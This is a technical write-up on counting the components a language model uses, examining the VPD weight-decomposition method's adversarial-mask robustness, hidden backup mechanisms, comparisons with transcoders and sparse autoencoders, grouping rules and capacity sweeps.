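The coefficients are hard to compare because the losses are on such different scales. At the end of training, the remainder term made up about 24 of the total loss of 24.62, although the average squared difference per weight was only 0.0000024. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the remainder term's coefficient needs little tuning. The importance coefficient and the two learning rates, one for the decomposition and one for the adversary, usually need the most tuning. The importance coefficient and the adversary's learning rate directly affect which subcomponents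 count as used.

VPD also has a much more powerful importance predictor. It replaces SPD's tiny networks with a single transformer that reads the activations entering all the decomposed matrices at every position in the text, including later ones. Reading later positions should help because a subcomponent at one token may matter only for a prediction several tokens later. Based on its published dimensions, the predictor has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model being decomposed.

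A smaller change corrects a mistake in SPD. When the importance penalty was too strong, SPD sometimes split subcomponents, which looked like feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced this to a mathematical bug in the function that limits importances to between 0 and 1. The function let some masks fall below zero, and fixing this removed most of the splitting.

### How much of the model do the used parts reproduce?

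Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. Each layer has six weight matrices, four for attention and two for the MLP, and they applied VPD to all 24. They left out the embedding matrix, which in this model also turns the final vectors into predictions. With 50,277 tokens and 768 dimensions, that matrix holds about 39 million of the weights, so any count of components covers only the other 28 million.

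Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as training the model. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 stayed in use and about 205 were active per token. The next table gives the model's cross-entropy on new text when different sets of subcomponents are on. In every row except the first, the other subcomponents are off.

| What is on | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
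|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Used ones fully, the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the share of its total training compute that the original model had needed to predict as well as the altered model does. With only the used subcomponents on, the model predicts about as well as the original did after 11.8% of its training. Models improve very slowly late in training, so near the top of this scale an increase of just 0.01 in cross-entropy lowers the share by almost 18 percentage points. An increase in cross-entropy from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 21%.

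The second, third and fourth rows do not all agree, so the unused subcomponents have some effect. Switching them all back on lowers cross-entropy from 2.94 to 2.72, a noticeable improvement, even though each one may be negligible on a given token.

The training loss doesn't include how well the model runs on the used subcomponents alone, so the 2.94 is more informative than it would otherwise be. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily bring that figure close to the original by adding it to the loss. They don't, because subcomponents can produce the right output in that one configuration without reflecting how the model works. End-to-end dictionaries have the same problem with cross-entropy.

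The VPD paper compares its result with the 10% that GPT-4 recovered with Gao and colleagues' dictionary inserted at a single point. VPD replaces every matrix in all four layers and recovers between 8% and 27%, depending on the masks. That's encouraging, but the two models differ enormously in size, and the measure depends on the shape of each model's training curve.

### How quickly a determined adversary breaks it

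To measure robustness, Bushnaq and colleagues ran new searches on 128 texts of 512 tokens each. After 20 steps, the adversary had raised the KL divergence to 0.83, compared with about 0.24 under random masks. The divergence reached 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. By 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than that because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens.

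All of this damage comes from subcomponents with little or no causal importance, together with the remainder. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore ruin the model's output, and training with three updates per step did not remove them. After 20 steps, the model's text is not complete nonsense. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust at 20 steps and not at all robust at 160 or more.

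They think much better robustness is possible and blame part of the weakness on a fairly primitive adversary. One suggestion is to concentrate the search on subcomponents that are used together on other texts in the batch. If turning those on degrades the model's predictions, we can't safely combine explanations of different texts into one. Combining works well at the extreme, where every subcomponent is on and the cross-entropy is 2.72. It is unclear whether the smaller collections we would want to study, such as all the subcomponents used in closing brackets, are equally safe.

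### Full robustness would be too strict

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring a decomposition to withstand every adversary would exclude some decompositions we should accept. In theoretical models of circuits in superposition, the inactive circuits each add a little interference, which mostly cancels because it is uncorrelated. An adversary with complete freedom can remove the circuits that push the output one way and keep those that push it the other way, turning harmless noise into a large error.

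In the earlier example, suppose we can tolerate a shift of $500\varepsilon$ in the output. Random masks typically produce a shift of about $29\varepsilon$, so all 10,000 subcomponents can count as unused. A perfect adversary can produce a shift of $500\varepsilon$ with only 1,000 subcomponents, 500 pushing each way. To stay within the limit, the decomposition would have to mark the other 9,000 as used. Switching from random to adversarial masks therefore raises the number of used subcomponents from 0 to 9,000, for the same network and tolerated error.

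This is why the adversary has to use the same mask values across a batch. Bushnaq and colleagues want it to find systematic flaws, where one choice of masks harms the model's output on many texts, rather than fit its masks to the noise in a single text. They give the example of someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology by switching off the subcomponents used only in biological contexts. Those masks are very unlikely to match the noise in an unrelated text, and if they did, the model would do worse only on that text. But if the decomposition is flawed, the edited model might fail on many texts that have nothing to do with biology.

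They leave open how robust a decomposition must be, but they suggest considering which ablations we would realistically perform and on which data, then requiring robustness to those. They accept that the inactive circuits contribute slightly to the output, so a description that omits these circuits is mostly faithful and much shorter.

A count of used components therefore depends on a tolerance that someone has to choose. In VPD, the tolerance depends on the strength of the importance penalty relative to the reconstruction losses, the number and size of the adversary's steps, and the number of texts that must share its masks. A count should be reported with those settings and the remaining divergence. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training the importance predictor to give a range of cut-offs, from ones that give short descriptions and lose some accuracy to ones that give long descriptions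 and lose almost none. We could then plot the number of used components against the allowed error.

The current test may also be stricter than necessary, because it works on subcomponents. If two subcomponents belong to a single mechanism, there may be no reason to test the network with only one of them on, but the adversary can still do so. Nobody yet knows how much this matters in practice, but where it does, it would raise the count.

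### Backups that the search cannot reveal

As in SPD, if either of two parts can do a job, only one has to count as used. The adversary searches for supposedly unused parts that cause harm, and the backup causes none.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, examined how much this could leave out. Their version of the method decomposes only the parts of a model needed for chosen inputs and leaves everything else in the remainder. They first built a toy transformer with a known backup. They trained it to copy a number while randomly disabling one or the other of its two attention layers, so that each learned to do the task alone.

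They then removed subcomponents one at a time, both from the full model and from a reduced model containing only the used ones. If a removal raised KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model but by more than 0.2 in the reduced one, something among the unused subcomponents was probably compensating. Many subcomponents in the toy transformer showed this pattern, so the decomposition had missed real copying machinery. There was preliminary evidence of the same problem in a language model decomposed for CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, but no sign of it in a decomposition for two short lines of Python.

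The test works for only a small share of subcomponents, so it can't be used to estimate how many are missing, but it changes what the count means. VPD looks for a small set of parts that is enough to produce the output, and that set can be smaller than the set of parts that contribute to it. This makes little difference to someone who wants a short explanation, but if someone is trying to erase a fact from a model, an uncounted backup could preserve it.

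### Does the decomposition follow the model's own path?

End-to-end dictionaries can produce the right output through computations the network doesn't perform. To see whether VPD has the same problem, Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with transcoders on the same model. They first used PLTs and CLTs trained in the usual way, to match the output of each MLP layer. When they replaced all four MLP layers, VPD raised cross-entropy less than the transcoders did for a given number of active parts. This held whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP output, or the total number of weights in the active parts.

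That comparison favours VPD, which trains on the model's final output. They therefore also trained transcoders end-to-end on KL divergence, and tested them under three replacement protocols:

- Error-propagating: all four MLP layers are replaced, and each transcoder reads the residual stream with the earlier transcoders' errors in it.
- Clean-input: all four are replaced, but each transcoder reads what its layer would have received in the original model.
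- Single-layer: only one MLP layer is replaced at a time.

A transcoder that reproduced its layer's computation exactly would do about equally well under all three. The table gives increases in cross-entropy. For the first two kinds of PLT, the matched figure is the best result.

| Method | Same protocol as in training | Different protocol |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs, clean-input | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 (error-propagating) |
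| PLTs, error-propagating | 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean-input) |
| PLTs, single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four at once) |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 under all three | |

An increase of 2.9 to 3.5 cuts the probability of the correct token by 94% to 97%. CLTs were similarly brittle. A transcoder trained on inputs containing earlier errors evidently learns to correct for them, and the correction does harm when the errors are absent. The transcoders in such a set depend on one another, so the number of latents describes the set more than the layers it replaced.

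VPD performs worse than the best transcoders under the transcoders' own protocol. With 16 active latents per layer, for example, clean-input PLTs raise cross-entropy by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as an expected consequence of faithfulness, since a model that learns to compensate for one particular pattern of errors should do better on that pattern.

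VPD may be stable for two reasons. First, its subcomponents are pieces of the original weights and run through the original nonlinear functions, so they have less freedom to compute something different from the original network. Second, random and adversarial masking exposes them to many kinds of partial replacement during training, including ones that resemble all three protocols, while each transcoder trained under only one. A transcoder trained on a mixture of protocols might also be more stable, and would be a useful control. The transcoders also trained on only 500 million tokens, about 1/26 as many as VPD, so their matched scores might improve with more data.

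A second check measures the error in hidden activations. Under random masks, their mean squared error was 0.41 for VPD, which isn't trained to match them. That is not far above the 0.33 of a version that is.

In attention layers, the decomposition still has some freedom to use different directions from the original model. One matrix produces a query, another produces a key, and only their dot product affects the output, so rotating both in the same way doesn't change the output. Adversarial masks should discourage this, because a partly masked key has to work with the original query. Even so, Vigouroux and Sharkey consistently find that the output directions of the query and key matrices are less reproducible than the rest, which suggests some drift from the original model's directions.

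### Objections from outside

When Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the method depends on each part being needed for only a few tokens, whereas the circuits that matter most for safety might be active much more often. The researchers replied that VPD can find parts that are in constant use. In one attention layer, for instance, it captured the general behavior of attending to the previous token with two subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, which are important almost everywhere. They conceded that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if all of them are in use on every token. Counting the subcomponents in such a layer would give the number of rank-one pieces that are always needed, but not the number of circuits they form.

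Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) raise a broader challenge in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They trained VPD on one weight matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. To test interpretability, they showed a language model five texts, four on which a component was active and one on which a different component was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, but only 0.20 on Gemma and 0.22 on Qwen. Bushnaq and colleagues had found VPD competitive with ordinary transcoders on a similar test of the original four-layer model, once they ignored importances below 0.1. Cao and colleagues tried that cut-off too, but the scores on Gemma and Qwen stayed near chance.

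They also tested editing by choosing a feature from a separate SAE, removing the weight components that seemed to affect it most, and measuring how well the change was confined to that feature. VPD's components did no better than randomly chosen ones, with ratios of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 on the three models, where 1 means equal to random. Their own method's ratios were 3.1, 2.7 and 6.7.

Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to VPD's training signal, which travels back from the final output through all the later layers. Their method instead trains each set of components to reproduce the output of its own matrix. Adding that objective to VPD raised its interpretability scores only slightly, to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24, so the training signal can't be the whole explanation. They also found that VPD's ablation losses had mixed effects on VPD and usually made a transcoder-based alternative worse.

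This is the best evidence so far that VPD's results may not carry over to larger models. But it comes from the developers of a competing method, and poor tuning may account for some of it, since Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD usually needs new settings for each model. The tests also measure whether components are easy to interpret and edit, but not whether the unused ones are harmless to remove in any combination, which must be true for a count to be meaningful.

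The competing method does not avoid the counting problem. It ties each weight component to a latent in an activation dictionary, without requiring the components to add up to the original weights or testing them by ablation. The researcher also fixes the number of components and the average number active per token in advance, as in a TopK dictionary. The components may be more useful for editing a model, but nothing in the training would prevent a mechanism from splitting when more components are available.

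## Deciding what counts as one used component

After VPD finishes training, we still have to turn its output into a count. For the four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues report 38,912 subcomponents at the start of training, 9,972 alive at the end, and 205 in use on an average token. The starting number is a setting, but the other two depend on how much a subcomponent has to matter before we call it used, and on what we accept as a single component.

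### From 38,912 subcomponents to 205 per token

Each of the four layers started with 9,728 subcomponents. The matrix leading into the MLP neurons had 3,072, and the matrix leading out had 3,584. In attention, the query and key matrices had 512 each. The value and output matrices, which carry the information that attention moves between positions, had 1,024 each.

A subcomponent is alive if its causal importance, averaged over all tokens, is above one millionth. L0 counts a subcomponent as active whenever its causal importance is above zero. The table numbers layers from zero.

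| Layer | Alive count | L0 | L0 as a share of the alive count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

The model uses the average alive subcomponent on about one token in fifty, but the range is wide. In layer 1, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens, and they are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Each adds one to the alive count, as does a subcomponent that is important on only one token in 100,000.

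Layer 1 has unusually few alive subcomponents, with 15 in the query matrix, 48 in the key matrix, 226 in the value matrix, 97 in the attention output matrix and 462 in the two MLP matrices. The layer may do less than the others, but Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that its decomposition is "somewhat pathological", partly because its MLP subcomponents often act on the same neurons at the same time. If VPD failed to separate this layer properly, the total for the network is also wrong. The total would be 11% higher if layer 1 had as many alive subcomponents as layer 2, and 29% higher if it had as many as layer 0.

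A dead subcomponent can still contain nonzero weights. The 15 alive query subcomponents in layer 1 add up to a matrix of rank 15 at most, while the original query matrix can have a rank of up to 768. The rest of the original matrix must be in the dead subcomponents or the remainder. VPD classifies that part as removable, but this doesn't show that its weights are zero.

### Where to draw the line between alive and dead

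The cut-off of one in a million applies to average importance, so a subcomponent can reach it with an importance of 1 on one token in a million, or 0.01 on one token in 10,000. A subcomponent that the model needs on only one token in ten million counts as dead, even if it is essential on that token.

For a new model, Bushnaq and colleagues recommend looking at the logarithms of all the mean importances at the end of a trial run. These values typically drop sharply between the alive subcomponents and the dead ones. When the drop is steep, the exact cut-off matters little, because few subcomponents lie near it.

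They find mean importance much more useful than counting the tokens on which a subcomponent fires at all. Subcomponents often have tiny, meaningless importances, which make it hard to choose a cut-off for firing. For example, a subcomponent with an importance of 0.00001 on every hundredth token fires 10,000 times per million tokens. Counting any firing would class it as alive, even though its mean importance is only one in ten million, which is low enough to class it as dead.

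The training schedule helps to produce the gap. The power $p$ in the importance penalty, $|g|^p$, falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. At $p=2$, an importance of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the penalty, so there is almost no pressure to remove it. At $p=0.4$ it adds 0.16, about a fifth as much as an importance of 0.5. Keeping many small importances therefore adds a lot to the penalty late in training, and L0 falls. The count therefore also depends on the final value of $p$.

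Changing the definition of "alive" can substantially change the count for the same decomposition. To test the effect of capacity, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the main VPD run with runs that had half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it activated at least once per million tokens, and found 6,500 to 7,000 alive subcomponents in each of the four runs. For the main run, this is about 30% to 35% fewer than the 9,972 counted under the other definition.

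The lower figure is puzzling because this rule should give the higher one. An importance can't exceed 1, so a subcomponent with a mean above one in a million must have some importance on more than one token in a million. If any importance above zero counts as firing, every subcomponent that passes the mean-importance test should therefore pass the firing test too. The second count may be lower because it used a higher threshold for firing, such as the 0.1 that the researchers use elsewhere. Or it may have covered only the MLP matrices, since the experiment compares VPD with transcoders, which replace only MLP layers. The two figures shouldn't be treated as measurements of the same thing, and comparisons of alive counts between models should use the same rule for both.

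L0 also depends on a cut-off, and the figure of 205 counts every subcomponent with an importance above zero. Keeping only those above 0.1 raises the model's cross-entropy from 2.94 to 2.95, so the weakest ones contribute very little and a shorter list would describe each token almost as well.

### When one subcomponent does several jobs

Each subcomponent has rank one, which limits what it can do, but a single subcomponent can sometimes contain several unrelated mechanisms. Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) describes a network that is an especially clear example.

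The network contains many small circuits but runs only one at a time. Its neurons are divided into equal blocks, and each circuit uses a different pair of blocks. The input comes with a code for the pair and starts in one of the two blocks. In the next layer, a large negative bias shuts off every block except the other one in the pair, and the weights between the two blocks carry out one step of the circuit. In the following layer, the result returns to the first block, and it keeps alternating between the two. Because every pair of blocks has its own weights, there can be many more circuits than blocks, and inactive circuits cause no error.

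Bushnaq and colleagues consider a version with 64 circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide. Take the eight circuits that start from the same neuron. Each one reads that neuron and writes to a different target, so its piece of the weight matrix is $w_j\,e_j e_1^\top$, where $e_1$ is the direction of the shared neuron, $e_j$ is the direction of the target and $w_j$ is the weight. The sum of the eight pieces is

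$$\sum_{j=1}^{8} w_j\,e_j e_1^\top = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{8} w_j e_j\Big) e_1^\top$$

This is again a rank-one matrix. It writes to all eight targets at once, which is harmless because the bias shuts off seven of them. VPD can therefore represent the 64 circuits with either 64 subcomponents or eight. Each input needs exactly one subcomponent in both cases, so the importance penalty is the same and does not favor separating the circuits.

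There were signs of this in real decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activation pointed strongly along the direction they read and the other when it pointed the opposite way. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added the frequency penalty, which charges more per use for a subcomponent that the model uses often. Let $s_c$ be the sum of $|g|^p$ for subcomponent $c$ over a batch of $N$ tokens. If the importances are all 0 or 1, this is the number of tokens that need it. Together, the importance and frequency penalties are

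$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c\Big(\beta_3 + \beta_4\log_2(1+s_c)\Big)$$

In the main run, $\beta_3$ was 0.0002, $\beta_4$ was 0.0001, and a batch had 32,768 tokens. Suppose the ping-pong network's 64 circuits are equally common. With eight subcomponents, each is used on 4,096 tokens per batch, and the penalty per use is $0.0002 + 0.0001\times 12 = 0.0014$. In the separated solution, with 64 subcomponents, each is used on 512 tokens, and the penalty per use is 0.0011, which is 21% lower. Without the frequency penalty, the penalty per use would be 0.0002 in both cases.

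The researchers chose this formula largely by trial and error, though they also offer a theoretical reason for it. An error in a frequently used subcomponent affects more tokens, so a description of the network must specify that subcomponent more precisely, which takes more bits. They aren't confident that the formula is the best choice.

When the penalty's strength, $\beta_4$, is too low, VPD tends to find fewer subcomponents, and these mix unrelated functions. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest starting with $\beta_4$ at half of $\beta_3$ and adjusting it if there are problems. Batch size also affects the penalty, because $s_c$ is a total over the batch. Doubling the batch doubles $s_c$ and adds about 0.0001 to the penalty on each use, which has the same effect as raising $\beta_3$ by half.

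The penalty doesn't distinguish a mixture of unrelated circuits from a single mechanism that many tokens need. It would also fall if VPD split that mechanism into eight near-copies. Only the ablation losses discourage this split, since the copies would interfere with one another when switched back on. As we strengthen the penalty to get more separation, the count depends more on how well those losses work.

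Some mixed subcomponents remain in the finished decomposition. A language model that labelled the subcomponents described one in layer 1 as responding to function words in one direction and content words in the other. Another, in the MLP of layer 0, is important on female names and words associated with women, and in various other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. To the extent that such subcomponents do more than one job, the count of 9,972 understates the number of jobs.

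### When several subcomponents do one job

The opposite error is to count one mechanism several times. The decomposition has a value subcomponent in layer 1 that is important mainly on opening angle brackets, and two in layer 2 that are important on the same tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues group all three into a single component. They worked out an explicit grouping procedure for VPD, whereas with SPD researchers had to use their own judgement.

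It uses APD's description length, but applies it after training. Suppose the subcomponents form $k$ groups. Group $i$ is in use on a token if at least one of its members has an importance above 0.01, and $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which this happens. Its rank $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. The total cost is

$$L_{\text{MDL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\,r_i\big)$$

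As in APD, $\log_2 k$ is the number of bits it takes to name a group.

The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group and calculates how much each possible merge would change the objective it is minimizing. It then picks one of the best merges at random, because always taking the best one could lead to a poor grouping later. The best merge has an 18% chance of being picked, and the top five together have a 63% chance. The procedure repeats these steps until only one group is left. The researchers then go back to the point where further merges stopped lowering the objective and take those groups as the components.

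The condition for merging two single subcomponents is the same as in APD. If the two are equally common, and $q$ is the share of each one's tokens that also need the other, merging lowers the cost when

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

(The paper's formula for the change in cost uses the number of tokens that need both parts where it should use the number that need either. Taken literally, it would make every merge look worthwhile. The condition above, which the paper also gives, is correct.)

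With 10,000 groups, a name costs 13.3 bits, and the condition gives these limits:

| How often each part occurs with the other | They merge if $\alpha$ is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 60 |
| 99% | 658 |

Setting $\alpha$ to 5 merges parts that coincide half the time, while setting it to 20 merges only those that coincide more than about 75% of the time, so two people using these settings would report different numbers of components from the same subcomponents. The limits on $\alpha$ also tighten as merging proceeds, because group names get shorter as fewer groups remain. With 1,000 groups left, parts that coincide half the time merge only if $\alpha$ is below 5.0.

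These limits assume that the two parts are equally common. A subcomponent important on 1% of tokens always coincides with one important on every token, but the two merge only if $\alpha$ is below 0.13, because the merged group would include the rarer part on the 99% of tokens that don't need it. The nearly constant subcomponents in layer 1 therefore don't merge with everything around them.

Bushnaq and colleagues did not test $\alpha$ carefully because they could usually interpret the subcomponents without grouping them. They also point out that the procedure uses only importances at the same token position. In an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it, the query may matter at one position and the key at another. The procedure could then count them as two components even though neither works without the other.

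A later experiment at Goodfire gives some idea of how well grouping by co-occurrence works. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten measures of which subcomponents belong together, using 20 published SPD and VPD decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms. A perfect grouping scores 1 and chance scores 0. Co-occurrence scored 0.99 using the full range of importances and 0.98 counting only those above 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.01, the default in the VPD paper, it scored 0.76, though the size of that drop is very uncertain. The gradient-based alternatives scored 0.25 or less.

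These tests gave the procedure the correct number of groups, so they show that co-occurrence can sort subcomponents into the right groups, but not that it can find how many groups there are. Grouping by co-occurrence also depends on informative importances, and it did no better than chance on 27 artificial decompositions built with known groups.

Mayner also grouped the subcomponents of the four-layer language model, and chose the number of groups that least degraded the model's output when only some groups were on. Of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 groups, 1,024 degraded it least. This figure is rough, because each option was twice the last and the scores were averaged over three grouping methods. Still, the choice of unit can change the count about tenfold. The model uses nearly 10,000 components if each alive subcomponent counts as one, but roughly 1,000 if each group does.

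### Comparing subcomponents with transcoder latents

VPD's L0 of 205 isn't directly comparable to the L0 of a set of transcoders, because VPD decomposes attention as well as the MLP layers, while the transcoders leave attention intact. The units also differ within an MLP layer. A PLT latent covers the whole step from the layer's input to its output. A VPD subcomponent belongs to one of the layer's two matrices, so it maps either the layer's input to the neurons or the neurons to the layer's output, and the whole step needs subcomponents of both kinds.

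Latents and subcomponents also differ in what makes them active. A latent is active when its strength is above zero. A subcomponent responds to a direction, and almost any activation lies partly along that direction, so counting every response would make nearly all subcomponents active all the time. VPD counts a subcomponent as active only if the output depends on it. In the sentence "I'd like to do something like this", one subcomponent in layer 2 responds strongly to the verbs "do" (12.7) and the first "like" (19.1), and has an importance of 1 on both. It responds only weakly (2.9) to the second "like", which isn't a verb, and has an importance of 0 there.

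Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared the methods using three measures of sparsity:

- Active parts per module, which means latents per transcoder or subcomponents per weight matrix.
- Active parts per MLP output, which allows for the two matrices that VPD uses in each MLP layer and for the several layers to which a CLT latent writes.
- Active parameters, the total number of weights in all the active parts.

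In this model, a PLT latent reads with one vector of 768 numbers and writes with another, so it has 1,536 weights, not counting its offset. An MLP subcomponent has a vector of 768 numbers on one side and one of 3,072 on the other, for a total of 3,840 weights. The largest CLT latents, which read at the first layer and write to all four, also have 3,840. The next table gives the three measures for two hypothetical replacements of one MLP layer.

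| Measure | PLT with 16 active latents | VPD with 8 active subcomponents per matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Per module | 16 | 8 |
| Per MLP output | 16 | 16 |
| Active parameters | 24,576 | 61,440 |

VPD uses half as many parts as the PLT by the first measure, the same number by the second, and two and a half times as many weights by the third. Which method is sparser could therefore depend entirely on the measure.

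The PLTs and CLTs that Bushnaq and colleagues trained locally had dictionaries of about 4,000 or 32,000 latents, with an average of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active at once. VPD's advantage over them held under all three measures, so it is unlikely to come from a definition of a part that favors VPD, though it may still come from training on the model's output.

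## Checking whether the count settles as capacity grows

Once we have chosen a unit and a cut-off, we can test whether the count reflects the network or mainly the capacity we gave the method. To do this, we train the method several times with different capacities and compare the alive counts. If the network has a limited number of parts and the method finds them, the count should stop rising once the capacity is large enough to include them all.

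The comparison is also fair only if L0 stays roughly constant and the altered model reproduces the original output about equally well at each dictionary size. A larger dictionary that captures more of the model's behaviour may legitimately need more latents, and the penalty that lowers L0 also kills latents.

A single run with spare capacity proves little. The end-to-end dictionary in layer 6 of GPT-2 small used only 22,000 of its 46,080 latents, yet its count still rises when the dictionary is larger. We need at least two capacities, and it helps to express the result as growth per doubling. If capacity goes from $C_1$ to $C_2$ and the alive count from $A_1$ to $A_2$, the average growth per doubling is

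$$\left(\frac{A_2}{A_1}\right)^{1/\log_2(C_2/C_1)} - 1$$

Each time capacity doubles, the count grows by 100% if the method uses all of its capacity and by 0% if the count has settled. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, capacity grew 34-fold and the number of alive features grew about 12-fold, or roughly 60% per doubling of capacity.

### End-to-end dictionaries keep growing

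Braun and colleagues varied the starting size of their layer 6 dictionaries and kept all other settings fixed, including the sparsity coefficient. With all three losses, larger dictionaries had more alive latents. They also degraded the output less at a given L0, but this improvement shrank as the dictionaries grew and stopped at around 60 latents per dimension, the size used in the main experiments.

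Quality and size changed together, so this isn't a clean test. Below 60 latents per dimension, some of the added latents were evidently useful. Near the top of the range, adding more brought almost no improvement, but the count still rose. In a preliminary look at the one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, Braun and colleagues found that five latents per dimension could give a good trade-off between L0 and cross-entropy, with fewer alive latents. Using 60 there would raise the count with little improvement in quality.

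The alive count also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. Braun and colleagues noticed that dictionaries with larger gradients during training tended to have fewer alive latents. In layer 6, the average gradient norm was 0.12 for the local dictionary (26,000 alive), 0.59 for the end-to-end one (22,000) and 3.27 for the later-layer one (15,000). The pattern is weaker in layer 10, where the later-layer dictionary had the smallest gradients (0.24) but no more alive latents than the end-to-end one.

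They then raised the learning rate above their default of 0.0005. All three kinds of dictionary needed fewer alive latents for the same cross-entropy increase, and the effect was stronger for the two end-to-end kinds. Up to a point, higher rates did little harm to the trade-off between L0 and cross-entropy, which sometimes improved for very sparse dictionaries and was similar or worse for less sparse ones. They kept the default because higher rates made training unstable, with L0 falling at first and then climbing steadily, especially in later layers. They expect that changing the sparsity penalty during training could help. If it does, the same method could give noticeably lower counts for the same model.

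Longer training also lowers the count, at least for the plain end-to-end loss. As the number of training texts rose from 50,000 to 800,000, the dictionary trained with that loss used fewer and fewer alive latents for a given cross-entropy increase. The later-layer dictionary stopped improving at 400,000 texts, and the local one changed little after 200,000. The main experiments used 400,000 texts, so more training would have improved the dictionary that gave the end-to-end figure of 22,000.

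The count unsurprisingly keeps rising under an output loss, since splitting latents can reduce that loss for the same reason as in a local dictionary. Separate latents for "led by" and "stop by" can match the effect on the next-token prediction more closely than a single latent for "by", which lowers the KL divergence without changing L0. An inactive latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the loss doesn't measure whether activating it would do harm. The extreme case from local dictionaries, with one latent for every activation vector, also has a KL divergence of zero.

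Training on the output therefore removes one cause of a high count, latents that represent information the model doesn't use, but it doesn't prevent splitting. A lower alive count doesn't guarantee less splitting either. Braun and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same kind trained with different sparsity coefficients, and found that latents in the dictionaries with fewer alive latents were, on average, more similar to their nearest neighbours.

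### VPD's count stays flat

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the capacity test on their four-layer language model, training VPD with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 subcomponents of the main run. They compared these runs with PLTs and CLTs that had about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. They counted a latent or subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens, the second of their two cut-offs. The table also includes the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, whose cut-off was once in 10 million tokens.

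| Method | Capacity | Alive count | Growth per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local SAEs, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million to 34 million | About 1 million to 12 million | About 60% |
| PLTs and CLTs, four-layer model | 4,000 to 32,000 | Close to capacity | Close to 100% |
| VPD, four-layer model | 19,456 to 155,648 | 6,500 to 7,000 | At most 2.5% |

Sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same in all four VPD runs, so the flat count didn't come with a loss of quality. The cut-off for counting a subcomponent as alive doesn't explain the flat count either. If the largest run had spread its roughly 205 active subcomponents per token evenly over its whole capacity, each subcomponent would have been active about 1,300 times per million tokens, which is well above the cut-off.

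The result is more impressive because VPD's frequency penalty is lower when several rarely used subcomponents replace one frequently used one. The penalty therefore favored splitting mechanisms when there was more capacity, but training apparently did not split them.

VPD splits weights instead of predicting activations, trains on the final output, and requires unused parts to be removable in any combination, so the comparison with transcoders doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these choices. Bushnaq and colleagues don't specify whether the transcoders in this sweep trained on local activations or on the output. The GPT-2 results suggest the training target matters less than it might seem, since the number of alive latents rose with dictionary size even under an output loss.

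L3D used most of its extra subnetworks in the squaring network, so working with weights or gradients isn't enough by itself to make the count settle. That example is tiny, but L3D has neither the sum constraint nor the ablation tests, which fits the view that these keep VPD's count from growing.

### Could something else hold the count down?

The smallest VPD run had almost three times as many subcomponents as it used. All four runs are therefore on the flat part of the curve, and the sweep doesn't show the count rising before it levels off. If VPD were run with only 2,000 or 5,000 subcomponents, used nearly all of them and reproduced the output less well, we could be more confident that it needs about 7,000.

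Alternatively, training may fail to use the extra subcomponents even where they would help. Dictionaries have this problem when most of their latents die in training, so the number that survive can't be taken as the number of features. VPD guards against this with an importance function that lets a small gradient through to subcomponents whose importance is zero, so they can become active again. But Bushnaq and colleagues advise that training works best when capacity is within about a factor of two of the true number of subcomponents, and the largest run had more than 22 times as many subcomponents as it used.

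We can't distinguish these explanations by checking that reconstruction and sparsity stay constant, because a run that leaves its extra capacity unused would perform like a smaller run in either case. A better test would be to split each subcomponent of a solution in two and start training from there. If the split solution is worse, training should undo the split. The results on SPD's toy networks are somewhat reassuring, because SPD found the expected mechanisms there and left surplus capacity unused.

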